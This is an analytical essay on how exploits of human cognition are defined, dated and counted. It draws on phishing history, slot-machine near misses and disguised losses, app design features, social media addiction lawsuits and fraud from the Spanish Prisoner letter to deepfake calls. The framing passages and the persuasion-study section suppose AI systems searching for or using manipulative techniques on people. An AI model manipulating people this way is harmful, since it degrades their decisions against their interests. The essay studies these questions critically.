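# How fast new exploits in human cognition have been discovered, and how many may remain

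## What an exploit in human cognition is and how its discovery can be dated

In computer security, an exploit is a working method of using a flaw in a system, and some researchers now apply the word to human minds. Human judgment, attention and motivation go wrong in regular ways, and some people profit from this. Slot machines pay out at unpredictable moments, which keeps players at the machine. Fraudsters write letters in the name of someone the reader trusts. Online shops use dark patterns, which are interface designs that lead users into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make.

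Security engineers already ask questions about software exploits that also apply to exploits in human cognition. Is the discovery of new exploits speeding up? Do discoverers find unknown flaws in human judgment, or new ways to use flaws that swindlers knew centuries ago? How many exploits remain? The answers matter for forecasts about AI because a system that talks with millions of people could also search for exploits, and it would find fewer if the supply were nearly exhausted.

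### Weakness, technique and channel

A *weakness* is a regular feature of human judgment, attention or motivation that others can use to influence people against their own interests. A *technique* is a repeatable procedure that uses one or more weaknesses, and a *channel* is the medium through which it reaches people, such as letter, telephone, email, app or chatbot. An *exploit* is a weakness together with a technique that demonstrably uses it.

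Phishing is impersonating a trusted party in a message to obtain money, credentials or access. For example, an email that appears to come from a bank's security department warns that the bank will lock the customer's account at midnight unless the customer confirms a password, and it links to a copy of the bank's website. The email relies on two weaknesses. People tend to do what an authority asks, and they check less carefully when time seems short. The technique is the whole procedure of posing as the bank, inventing a problem, setting a deadline and supplying the link. Email is the channel, and sending the same warning by text message would still be the same exploit.

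A weakness in this sense need not be a defect. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, an online catalogue of ways to manipulate minds, treats vulnerabilities as potential for misuse and gives the norm of returning favors as an example. Society could hardly work without that norm, but anyone can abuse it by giving a small gift before making a large request. The catalogue also analyzes a fake bank text message much like the email above, but names a different weakness, loss aversion (people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains). Both readings are reasonable, so any count of weaknesses depends partly on who classifies them.

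Because the definition of an exploit includes the word "demonstrably", deference to authority needs evidence to qualify, and there is some. In spring 2004 an instructor at the US military academy at West Point emailed 512 cadets in the name of a fictitious colonel, with an office on a nonexistent floor, and told them to check their grades through a link. 80% clicked, according to EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*. One cadet explained that "it was from an Army colonel, so I figured it must be legitimate." But the exercise had no comparison group, and the mention of grades may explain many of the clicks. A larger study, *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, used nine simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks, and found that authority cues made employees more likely to click.

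It is less clear whether authority and urgency work better together. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Stressed for a Bit?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 153 workers each received one of four versions of a fake notice about a new dress code. The version that stressed urgency drew clicks from 49% of its recipients, compared with 47% for a threat of discipline, 38% for an appeal to authority and 31% for all three tactics together. The researchers suspect that combining tactics makes the deception easier to spot. The gap could also be chance, since each version went to fewer than 40 people on average, and no version was a plain notice for comparison.

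Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, also note that the effects of authority and urgency vary across populations and workplaces. When Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults to judge AI-written phishing emails, details that matched a person's job made a message more credible, while wrong or vague details aroused suspicion. An exploit is therefore a tendency whose success rate depends on the audience.

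Combinations also make exploits hard to count. Three tactics can be used alone or together in seven ways, and ten tactics in 1,023, so a catalogue that lists every combination as a separate exploit will practically never run out of entries. It is more useful to count a combination as new only when it has an effect that could not be predicted from its parts.

### Exploits and ordinary persuasion

A bank may also send a true warning that explains the fraud it has seen and invites the customer to call the number on the back of the card. That message changes behavior too, but through reasons the customer can check. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) base their definitions on this difference in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation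 as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Simon (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, where persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation skips that process by deceiving them.

This distinction is hard to apply in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, finds counterexamples to each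 of the main candidates.

Of the definitions of manipulation considered here, one given by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in 1978 comes closest to the notion of an exploit. It combines two ideas, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target, but leaves open what the two have in common. A definition needs to cover both peer pressure, which can work without trickery, and lies told without any pressure. It should not require secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulation by language models, describes manipulation as often covert, and a fake bank email does hide its purpose. But most people would also call a teenager who nags for a new phone or a relative who lays on guilt manipulative, though neither hides anything. Defining manipulation as any influence that does not work through reasons is too broad, because it would include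 a graphic warning about smoking that tells smokers nothing new.

Framing is a harder case. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though both statements are true. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who picks the first wording for the patient's good is manipulating the patient. We can count exploits without settling this, because a salesman could use the same wording to sell a useless operation. The weakness is real and the technique works whatever the speaker's motives, so both uses count as one exploit.

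A one-sided selection of true facts is harder to classify, because the listener can check every fact and still be misled. Much of the recent evidence on AI persuasion concerns borderline cases like this. If a chatbot changes minds mainly by supplying facts, it adds little to the list of known exploits, even where the effect on opinion is large.

An attempt at manipulation also has to work before it counts as an exploit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. It distinguishes harm in the process, which is present whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. How often the AI model used manipulative cues did not consistently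 predict whether people changed their beliefs or behavior, so a list of manipulative-looking messages is a poor guide to the number of working exploits.

### Four dates for one exploit

The origin of phishing is unusually well documented because one of its inventors wrote an account of it. In *Early Phishing*, Rekouche (2011) recounts learning the trick at age 16 on America Online (AOL), then a popular online service. In the summer of 1994, a fellow hacker explained how to pose as AOL staff and ask new subscribers for their passwords. The trick relied on authority and urgency from the start. The hackers chose an official-looking screen name, entered a chat room for newcomers and messaged each person about a problem with the records, threatening to disconnect those who did not reply.

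At first only a few people did this, by hand. In January 1995 Rekouche released AOHell, a free program that sent the messages automatically. AOL usually closed an attacker's account within five minutes, but in that time the program could reach 200 to 300 people. Its users launched thousands of attacks that year. The program also contains the first recorded use of the word "phishing". One of the group had earlier called the trick "fishing". Organized criminals took over from the early 2000s, with attacks that could reach millions of people.

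Scientific study of phishing came later. *Social Phishing* reports a 2005 experiment in which researchers at Indiana University sent students a harmless imitation of a phishing email. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% of the students entered their university password on a site that plainly did not belong to the university, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger with a university address. The researchers say this was the first study to establish a baseline success rate for phishing. The West Point exercise a year earlier had measured clicks, but without a control group.

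So a historian could date this one exploit by its first use (1994), its naming (1995), its first controlled demonstration (2005) or its first use at industrial scale. The last date depends on whether industrial scale means automation (1995) or professional crime (the early 2000s). The 1994 date is only the earliest that Rekouche can vouch for, since tricks to obtain passwords may be as old as computer networks.

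The weakness behind an exploit can be dated separately from the exploit itself. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of cognitive biases*, a volunteer chronology, credits Stanley Milgram's 1961 obedience experiment with demonstrating deference to authority, 33 years before the trick on AOL. The gap between a weakness being described and being named can be much longer. Pierre-Simon Laplace described expectant fathers who thought that a run of boys born in the neighborhood made a girl more likely for them. About a century later, a 1913 episode at the Monte Carlo casino gave this error one of its names. American politicians were jumping on bandwagons in 1848, but the first known use of "bandwagon effect" dates from 1906.

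These gaps can change the apparent pace of discovery. Suppose that swindlers were using ten exploits before 1900, and that psychologists demonstrated them one at a time between 1960 and 2000. Dating the exploits by first use would place all ten discoveries before 1900, while dating them by demonstration would show a new discovery every four years from 1960 on. A count based on naming or demonstration largely tracks the growth of psychology as a profession, and the chronology splits at 1972, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the concept of a cognitive bias.

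Each kind of date also distorts one end of the record. Swindlers seldom write about their methods, and the oldest first uses have left the fewest traces, so a count by first recorded use starts too low and then climbs too steeply. A count by first demonstration is too low for recent years. If eleven years usually pass between a technique's first use and the first experiment on it, as they did with phishing, then most techniques invented in the past decade are still missing from the scientific record, and discovery will seem to be slowing even if it is not.

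### Discovery curves and search effort

A discovery curve plots the running total of distinct exploits known against time. It might bend upward, with each decade adding more than the last. This could happen because old finds help people make new ones, as when Rekouche's program inspired dozens of imitations within months, many with improvements. If that is the cause, AI systems that can draw on the whole record of past tricks should find many more. The curve could also bend upward only because more people are looking.

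A straight line, with about the same number of exploits found every decade, would mean that searchers had not yet noticeably depleted the supply, provided their effort stayed constant. In that case, AI that multiplied the search effort could multiply the finds, at least for a time.

Or the curve might flatten, a pattern called saturation, in which searchers keep looking but mostly rediscover what they already know. AI would then matter mainly because it can use familiar exploits at low cost and without tiring. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) takes a similar position, arguing that AI creates no new human biases but gives manipulators new means of exploiting existing ones. If that is right, the curve for weaknesses could be nearly flat while the curve for techniques still climbs, and a single combined curve would hide the difference.

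A discovery curve that has leveled off also reflects only the methods people have tried, and it can rise again when a new channel appears. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy includes the Mosquito, a device that drives young people away from a place with a high-pitched whine that older adults cannot hear. Nobody working by letter or telephone would have found that weakness, however long they searched.

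Raw totals are therefore a poor basis for judging the supply of exploits, and some don't count exploits at all. Francia and colleagues cite an industry group's figure of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, which measures how often criminals used phishing, not whether they invented new techniques. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy held more than 350 entries in August 2024, according to the program for *Hacking Things That Think* (2024), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. But those entries cover humans, animals and AI systems. Its index lists deference to authority, a weakness, alongside business email compromise, a technique, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool machines.

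Even a clean count of exploits means little unless we also know how many people, how many experiments and how much money went into the search. Suppose psychologists find 10 exploits with 100 experiments in one decade and 20 more with 1,000 experiments in the next. The number found per decade has doubled, but the rate per experiment has fallen from one in 10 to one in 50, as we would expect if the supply were shrinking.

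Effort is also the hardest thing to measure. Psychologists publish many of their experiments, but often not the failed ones. Fraudsters publish almost nothing, and the scripts that fooled nobody are lost. Statisticians can estimate how many items a search has missed from how often it finds the same ones again, but most catalogues of human weaknesses don't record repeats.

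## Gambling machines and apps that use unpredictable rewards

Slot machines exploit people's response to unpredictable rewards. Gambling operators were using this exploit long before psychologists studied it, and designers have kept adding to it. Plaintiffs in American courts now argue that phone apps work the same way. This history is a small test of whether designers have found new weaknesses or only new ways to use old ones.

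### Fixed and variable schedules

Much of the science of unpredictable rewards comes from experiments on pigeons. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the American psychologists Charles Ferster and B.F. Skinner recorded how hungry pigeons pecked at a disk under different rules for which pecks brought food. A fixed-ratio schedule delivers food after a set number of pecks, such as ten. A variable-ratio schedule changes the number unpredictably around an average, so food might come after 3 pecks, then after 19 more, then after 8 more.

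Both schedules reward work, so they produce fast pecking, but a bird on a fixed schedule pauses after each meal because the next peck never brings food. On a variable schedule the next peck might, so the bird hardly pauses and pecks at a high, steady rate. When the food stops altogether, a bird used to unpredictable food keeps pecking much longer than one that used to get food for every peck.

Random payouts make it hard to tell when a gambling machine has stopped paying, which helps to explain this persistence. Suppose a machine pays on one play in ten, at random. The chance of losing 22 plays in a row is 0.9^22, or about 10%, and anyone who keeps playing will have such a run after about 92 plays on average. If the machine paid on exactly every tenth play, ten straight losses would prove that it had stopped paying. With random payouts, a player who starts out 99% sure that the machine works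 should still be about 91% sure after 22 straight losses.

Strictly speaking, slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, as Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*. Chance decides each play, whereas a variable-ratio schedule in the laboratory often follows a list of numbers drawn up in advance. A modern machine runs through about 4.3 billion numbers at roughly a thousand per second, and the number it has reached when the player bets decides the result.

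Gambling machines return less than players put in, so something other than the payout must keep people playing. Pigeons make a similar mistake. *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans* (Zentall, 2021) describes an experiment in which one option always gave three pellets of food and the other gave ten pellets a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. The birds strongly preferred the gamble, although it gave them only two pellets on average. Their choice seemed to depend on the signal for ten pellets, and the far more common signal for no food hardly deterred them. Because people share this weakness with pigeons, it is probably much older than gambling.

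In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner wrote that the power of unpredictable reward schedules "has long been known to the proprietors of gambling establishments" (quoted in Karhulahti, 2024, *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design*). He offered no evidence of what the proprietors understood, but they had been running slot machines since the 1890s. The gap between first use and scientific demonstration was therefore at least half a century, compared with eleven years for phishing.

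### Virtual reels, near misses and disguised losses

Mechanical reels limited the prizes that a slot machine could offer. If each of three reels has 22 stopping positions and one jackpot symbol, the jackpot comes up once in 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 plays. A prize much larger than 10,648 bets would bankrupt the owner. In 1984 the inventor Inge Telnaes received an American patent for a way around this limit. A chip picks a position on a longer *virtual reel*, held in memory, and the visible reel stops at the corresponding place. If each virtual reel has 64 positions and only one leads to the jackpot symbol, the jackpot comes up once in 262,144 plays, although the visible reels look the same as before.

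Virtual reels also let designers control the number of *near misses*, which are losses that look almost like wins. Suppose the designer assigns six of the 64 positions to the blank just above the jackpot symbol and six to the blank just below it. The symbol will then stop right next to the winning line 12 times as often as on it, compared with twice as often on an evenly weighted reel. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) cites an examination of manufacturers' design documents that found near misses were much more frequent than chance would produce.

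In 1953, before the microchip was invented, Skinner proposed that near misses, in which a player almost hits the jackpot, make people more likely to keep playing. He observed that this encouragement "costs the owner of the device nothing". The suggested mechanism was conditioned reinforcement, in which a sight or sound that often accompanies a reward becomes rewarding in itself. Two cherries accompany every three-cherry win, so two cherries and a lemon might feel a little like winning.

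*Losses disguised as wins* arrived with video slot machines that accept bets on many lines at once, which spread in the 1990s. Barton and colleagues describe a player who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, for a total of 75. Some of the lines pay a total of 30 credits. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the music and animations of a win. Betting on many lines also makes payouts more frequent. If each line paid on one spin in 20, independently of the others, a single-line bet would pay 5% of the time and a 15-line bet would pay something 54% of the time. The lines on real machines share symbols, so the figures differ, but most players who bet on many lines will hear winning sounds far more often than if they bet on one.

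### Loot boxes, endless feeds and streaks

A *loot box* is an item in a video game whose contents stay hidden until the player opens it, often after paying. Histories of loot boxes usually begin with a ticket for a virtual capsule-toy machine in the Japanese version of the online game *MapleStory* in 2004. Shops had sold real capsule toys and sealed packs of trading cards for decades, so loot boxes brought an existing technique to video games. The change matters because game companies can sell boxes at any hour, without making a physical product, and can change the odds with an update.

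*Infinite scroll*, which the designer Aza Raskin developed in 2006, loads more items before the reader reaches the bottom of the page. This removes a natural moment to decide whether to go on. It works because people tend to continue what they are doing until something interrupts them, so it would work without unpredictable rewards, even if every item were equally interesting. In practice, a feed mixes dull posts with good ones, so each swipe has an unpredictable reward, like a play on a gambling machine.

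*Pull-to-refresh*, which Loren Brichter introduced in 2008 or 2009 in Tweetie, an app for reading Twitter, looks even more like a slot machine. The user drags the screen down, lets go and waits a moment to see whether anything new has come. But new messages arrive over time, and pulling more often does not bring more of them. Ferster and Skinner called this a variable-interval schedule, and it produced steady responding, but slower than a variable-ratio schedule did. We would therefore expect frequent checking, not the rapid, continuous play seen at slot machines.

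*Streaks* are completely predictable. In 2015 the messaging app Snapchat began counting the consecutive days on which two friends had sent each other pictures, and the count returns to zero if they miss a day. Streaks rely on loss aversion and on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Zentall reports the fallacy in pigeons too. Birds that had pecked a green key 10 times went back to finish the remaining 20 pecks, although a red key beside it would have fed them after 10.

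| Device | First use | What was new | Weakness it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | before 1953 | technique, if it works | taking resemblance to a win for progress |
| Weighted virtual reel | 1984 | technique | attraction to rare, large prizes |
| Loss disguised as a win | 1990s | technique | judging results by sound and light |
| Loot box | 2004 | channel | persistence under unpredictable rewards |
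| Infinite scroll | 2006 | technique | continuing until interrupted |
| Pull-to-refresh | 2008–2009 | channel | checking for unpredictable rewards |
| Streak | 2015 (Snapchat) | channel | loss aversion and sunk costs |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Streaks count as an old technique here because schools have long given prizes for perfect attendance, but someone who thinks the daily reset matters could call them new. It is harder to argue that any device in the table uses a weakness nobody had used before.

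### Whether near misses keep people playing

The near miss is the best-studied of these devices, but the evidence for its effect is weaker than its reputation suggests. Barton and colleagues searched the literature in November 2015, screened 455 studies and kept 51, of which 41 dealt with near misses. The studies' methods varied too much for them to combine the results into a single estimate.

Near misses affect how players feel. Nine studies found that near misses increased players' wish to continue or their persistence, and most studies that measured sweating, a sign of arousal, found an increase. The summary gives this figure as 10 of 11 studies, but the detailed results list only seven of ten. Players also tended to find near misses more unpleasant than other outcomes. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, a 2009 brain-imaging study,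 offers an explanation: players begin to expect a win as the reels slow down, and then don't get it.

The effects on gambling itself were much less consistent. After a near miss, players raised their bets in one study, lowered them in another and did not change them in a third. Three studies found no effect on how many times people played, and three found longer sessions.

Pisklak and colleagues found serious problems in the experiments usually cited as evidence that near misses make people play longer. In one, by Côté and colleagues, players saw 12 near misses and 9 wins before the wins stopped, and a near miss came right before every win. A win therefore followed 75% of near misses, so players had good reason to continue after seeing one, whereas near misses on real slot machines don't predict wins.

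In another classic experiment, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays and then removed both wins and near misses. The groups played about 6, 10 and 7 more times on average. The common claim that 30% is the most effective rate comes from this experiment, and *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats it. But a few very persistent players may have raised the average of the 30% group, and there were no near misses during the test to keep anyone playing. Ghezzi and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in three experiments. Only one found any effect of the near-miss rate, and in that experiment the most effective rate was 66%.

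In their own experiments, Pisklak and colleagues trained eight pigeons to peck to light up three circles from left to right, and gave them food when all three turned red. Once the birds had learned this, the researchers stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near misses, in which only the first two circles were red, or "far misses", in which only the last two were. If near misses encourage play, the birds should have pecked longer with near misses. They averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 with far misses. In a second version, where the losing circles turned blue, they averaged 678 with near misses and 573 with far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant.

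The human version began with 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on about one play in five. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. The 178 students who played on showed no significant difference between near misses and far misses. The data favored no difference by odds of a little over two to one, which is weak evidence, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect only a medium-sized effect. The students had also gained an average of 3 cents a play until the wins stopped, whereas casino gamblers lose money on average.

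A third experiment by the same group raises doubts about the method. Pigeons learned that a particular signal meant food, and they pecked at it eagerly. Yet showing them the signal after the food had stopped did not make them keep working any longer. If even a signal that reliably predicted food has no effect in this test, the test may be unable to detect a real near-miss effect. That makes the negative results less convincing, along with the older positive results, which came from the same kind of test.

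Choice experiments avoid this problem because they let animals pick between options while both still give rewards. In two such studies that Pisklak and colleagues review, pigeons consistently preferred the option without near misses. One possible reason is that near misses make the early symbols less reliable. Two red circles predict food well if a third always follows, but less well if it often doesn't. Rats seem to mistake near misses for wins. In one experiment they were more likely to press the lever for collecting food after a near miss than after a clear loss, even though pressing it without a win brought a time-out penalty. But they did not keep starting new rounds for longer than rats that had never seen near misses.

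People may differ from pigeons and rats, since they can tell themselves they almost won. Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, trained 24 recreational gamblers to associate near misses with either the word "loss" or the word "almost". Eye-tracking showed that those who had learned "loss" then paid less attention to near misses. This suggests that how people interpret a near miss matters, but the experiment was small and measured where people looked, not how long they gambled. However, the best evidence from a real casino, an analysis of 36 players at electronic roulette terminals, showed no sign that near misses led to longer play or more bets.

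Despite these doubts, *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss* still described stronger motivation after a near miss as a widely known phenomenon in 2026. Players do report this motivation, but an exploit has to change what they do, and near misses have not reliably done so.

### Stronger evidence for disguised losses

Researchers have done fewer studies of losses disguised as wins, but the results are more consistent. Barton and colleagues found 11 studies, all from 2010 or later. In five of them, players overestimated how often they had won. In one, 94% of players preferred machines with many lines, and high-risk gamblers preferred them especially strongly.

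Sounds seem to be an important part of the technique. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had people play a realistic simulator in which disguised losses came with either the usual cheerful sounds or the negative sound that also marked ordinary losses. They measured how long players paused before the next spin, since people tend to pause longer after a win. With the negative sound, players reacted to a disguised loss more as they would to an ordinary loss. The payouts fell short of the bets in both conditions, so the sound itself changed how players reacted.

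The evidence that disguised losses work as an exploit is therefore stronger than the evidence for near misses, at least for misleading people about their results. It is less certain that they make people lose more money. Players may like multi-line machines for other reasons, such as more frequent payouts. Nine of the 11 studies came from Canada, so replications by more groups elsewhere would help. A mistaken belief about winning may also matter less to the heaviest gamblers, one of whom said "I'm not playing to win" in an interview study that Karhulahti quotes.

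### Whether apps work like slot machines

Researchers still disagree about which features of a slot machine keep people playing, and the question is bound to be harder for apps. A social media app combines friends, news, entertainment and messages, any of which could explain heavy use. Karhulahti argues that researchers have not defined addictive design well enough to produce replicable results. To call the red dot on an app icon addictive, for instance, a researcher would need to show how it differs from other notifications and how users experience it. One catalogue lists 623 design patterns in video games, and many games combine a large number of them.

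A direct test would keep the content and number of rewards the same and change only their predictability. Half the users of an app might receive their "likes" at fixed times, and the other half at random moments. If the second group checked the app more often and kept checking for longer after the likes stopped, that would support the comparison with variable schedules. App companies could easily run this experiment as an A/B test, but they publish few of their A/B tests. None of the experiments on near misses and disguised losses described above involved a social media app.

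Courts have gone further than the research. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles ordered Meta, the owner of Instagram, and Google, the owner of YouTube, to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. Her lawyers called the apps a "digital casino" and pointed to infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Kaley testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes a post had received, which sounds like checking for unpredictable rewards. The companies replied that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, and pointed to records of abuse at home.

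The jury had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems and whether defective design had directly caused them. It did not have to decide which feature caused the harm, or whether any of them worked like a slot machine. Beauty filters, for example, have little to do with reward schedules. The verdict is evidence that the jury found the overall case convincing after a month of testimony, but it is much weaker evidence about whether unpredictable rewards caused the harm.

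Later rulings have the same limitation. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta has appealed. In August a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026). That limit, about three hours a day, reduces exposure to every feature at once.

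Thousands of other cases are pending, but most that came close to trial have settled. Later in August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. It also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features such as like counts. In November Snap settled with two teenagers just as their trial was due to open. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Carolina Rossini, who points out that companies don't admit liability by settling and that settlements set no precedent. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies have a decent defense, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person, but that they still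 fear losing in front of a jury.

The Meta settlement could still produce some of the missing evidence. If the company stops school-hours notifications at one time and limits like counts at another, researchers with access to the data could measure how much each change reduces use.

For now, the comparison with slot machines is plausible for feeds and likes, weaker for pull-to-refresh, and wrong for streaks. Loot boxes are the closest match because players often pay for a random prize, as casino gamblers do.

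### The pace of discovery in gambling and app design

Slot machines existed for about 90 years before the virtual reel, and then six of the seven devices in the table appeared between 1984 and 2015. Discovery may have sped up less than these dates suggest, because the table includes only devices that became famous and, as with fraud, the oldest attempts have left the fewest traces.

Designers also put much more effort into the search. Changing the odds on a mechanical machine meant rebuilding its reels, but a programmer can change the odds on a computerized one by editing a table of numbers. By the 2000s, many thousands of designers were working on games and websites, and they could see within days how users responded to a change. Six well-known devices in three decades may be few for so much work. We cannot calculate the success rate, because companies do not publish how many features they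 tried.

Designers kept finding new techniques and channels, but these relied on familiar weaknesses, at least two of which pigeons share. This is consistent with there being many techniques but few weaknesses left to discover. Designers may also have stayed close to what already made money. People who borrow from casinos will tend to find the weaknesses casinos use and miss any that casinos had no reason to look for.

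A count of exploits can fall if later research undermines earlier findings. Skinner described the near miss in 1953, and for decades anyone drawing a discovery curve would have included it. If the doubts of Pisklak and colleagues hold up, it should be removed, and other entries that rest on a few old experiments may have to be removed too. A count can also be too low, because exploits can be in use for years before researchers test them. The earliest studies of disguised losses in the review date from 2010, well over a decade after multi-line machines spread.

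## Fraud records from the Spanish Prisoner letter to phishing

Fraud has a longer written record than app design because victims complain to the police and some keep the letters. The record covers roughly two centuries and ten channels, which makes it a better test than gambling of whether people who exploit others find new weaknesses or reuse old ones.

### Letters from prison

In early 19th-century France, convicts wrote to strangers about hidden treasure. Eugène François Vidocq, a criminal who later founded a police force, saw such letters in jail and described them in his memoirs. Zeus News' *The 9 Lives of the Spanish Prisoner* quotes one that offered a casket of diamonds and 16,000 francs in gold, then described the writer's troubles. The French called these "letters from Jerusalem". In English the trick became known as the *Spanish Prisoner*. It is an early form of *advance-fee fraud*,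 in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a large one later.

The Appendix's *Proto-Spam* (2013) describes examples from British police files. In 1905 a London shopkeeper named Paul Webb heard from "Luis Ramos", who was supposedly dying in a military prison in Barcelona and wanted Webb to become his daughter's guardian. A "prison chaplain" later sent Ramos's will, his death certificate and a newspaper notice of his death, and only then asked for £59. Webb went to the police. Margaret McAllister, in Scotland, exchanged similar letters with the chaplain and sent £60.

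The letters appealed to pity as much as to greed, and some were personal. George Vooght, another Londoner, heard from a prisoner who claimed they were related through the prisoner's late wife, Mary. Vooght had a sister Mary whom he had not seen for many years, and Vooght's wife eventually sent £115. The matching name may have been luck, but Ramos mentioned his readers' dead relatives so often that he may have searched death notices for names. By the 1930s a swindler in Mexico City was choosing targets from *Who's Who*, a directory of prominent people, and typing dozens of letters, taking less care with each.

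According to Priceonomics, Nigerian swindlers sent similar offers by post and fax in the 1980s and later moved to email. They added the claim that the money was stolen, so anyone who agreed to help was joining a crime and had a reason not to call the police. Ramos had instead kept his readers quiet by warning that the authorities would harm his daughter.

### Eleven techniques and seven principles

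Most later frauds are forms of impersonation. Phishing spread from AOL to email, text messages and QR codes that open a fake website. Phishing by telephone is at least as old as phishing by email. *Spear phishing* adapts the message to one person or a small group. In *business email compromise*, the swindler poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer to redirect a payment. An intruder who already has a password can trigger *repeated login prompts* on the owner's phone until the owner approves one. *ClickFix* pages show a fake error with instructions for fixing it, and following them installs malicious software.

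In a *deepfake* video call, AI imitates the face and voice of a real person. In 2024, the engineering company Arup lost $25 million in Hong Kong after an employee joined a video conference in which every other participant was a deepfake. Ginis and Klein recount the case in an opinion piece on defending people against manipulation.

To compare the weaknesses behind these frauds, we need a list of weaknesses that someone drew up for another purpose. Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding scam victims*, offer one. Wilson and his colleagues had staged hundreds of common British scams on unsuspecting people for a BBC television series, *The Real Hustle*, and the two authors reduced them to seven principles:

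- *Distraction*: people absorbed in one thing miss what else is going on.
- *Social compliance*: people do what an authority tells them.
- *Herd*: people relax when others seem to be taking the same risk.
- *Dishonesty*: people who have joined in something shady cannot easily complain.
- *Kindness*: people like to help.
- *Need and greed*: people are easy to lead once a swindler knows what they want.
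- *Time*: people reason less when they have to hurry.

| Technique | First documented use | Channel | Weakness used | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish Prisoner letter | early 19th century | letter | kindness, need and greed | technique |
| Nigerian advance-fee offer | 1980s | letter, fax, later email | need and greed, dishonesty | technique |
| Phishing on AOL | 1994 | private online message | social compliance, time | technique |
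| Voice phishing | by 2002 | telephone | social compliance, kindness | channel |
| Text-message phishing | 2001–2005 | text message | social compliance, time | channel |
| Spear phishing | by 2004 | email | trust in familiar details | channel |
| QR-code phishing | early 2010s | printed or emailed code | distraction | channel |
| Business email compromise | about 2013 | email | social compliance, distraction | technique |
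| Repeated login prompts | about 2021 | phone notification | wanting an interruption to stop | technique |
| ClickFix page | 2024 | web page | following routine instructions | technique |
| Deepfake video call | by 2024 | video call | herd, trust in faces and voices | technique |

These are the latest plausible dates, and swindlers probably used most of the techniques earlier. The dates after 2005 are approximate and mostly mark the first public warnings or research. Even the dates for the best-documented techniques can be late. *Defending against Phishing Attacks* (2017) dates the first mention of "phishing" on the internet to January 1996, in a hacker newsgroup, and the first press warning to 1997. By then AOHell had been sending phishing messages automatically for one to two years. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025) dates spear phishing to 2005, but the West Point instructor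 sent cadets a tailored message in 2004.

The telephone entry is especially uncertain. Its date is the publication date of a book by the hacker Kevin Mitnick, whom Stajano and Wilson cite for posing as a policeman to a clerk at a law-enforcement agency. People surely lied about who they were on the telephone long before then. Callers can also exploit weaknesses other than deference. *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues* (hiblick, 2026) describes a caller who plays a recording of a screaming baby to make a support worker sympathetic and hurried.

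### Whether the weaknesses are old

Stajano and Wilson say that fraudsters used all seven principles for centuries before computers. If so, seven of the eleven techniques in the table rely entirely on old weaknesses. Four entries are only old procedures in a new channel and would not count as new exploits. Spear phishing is one of these, since the letter to Vooght used a name in much the same way.

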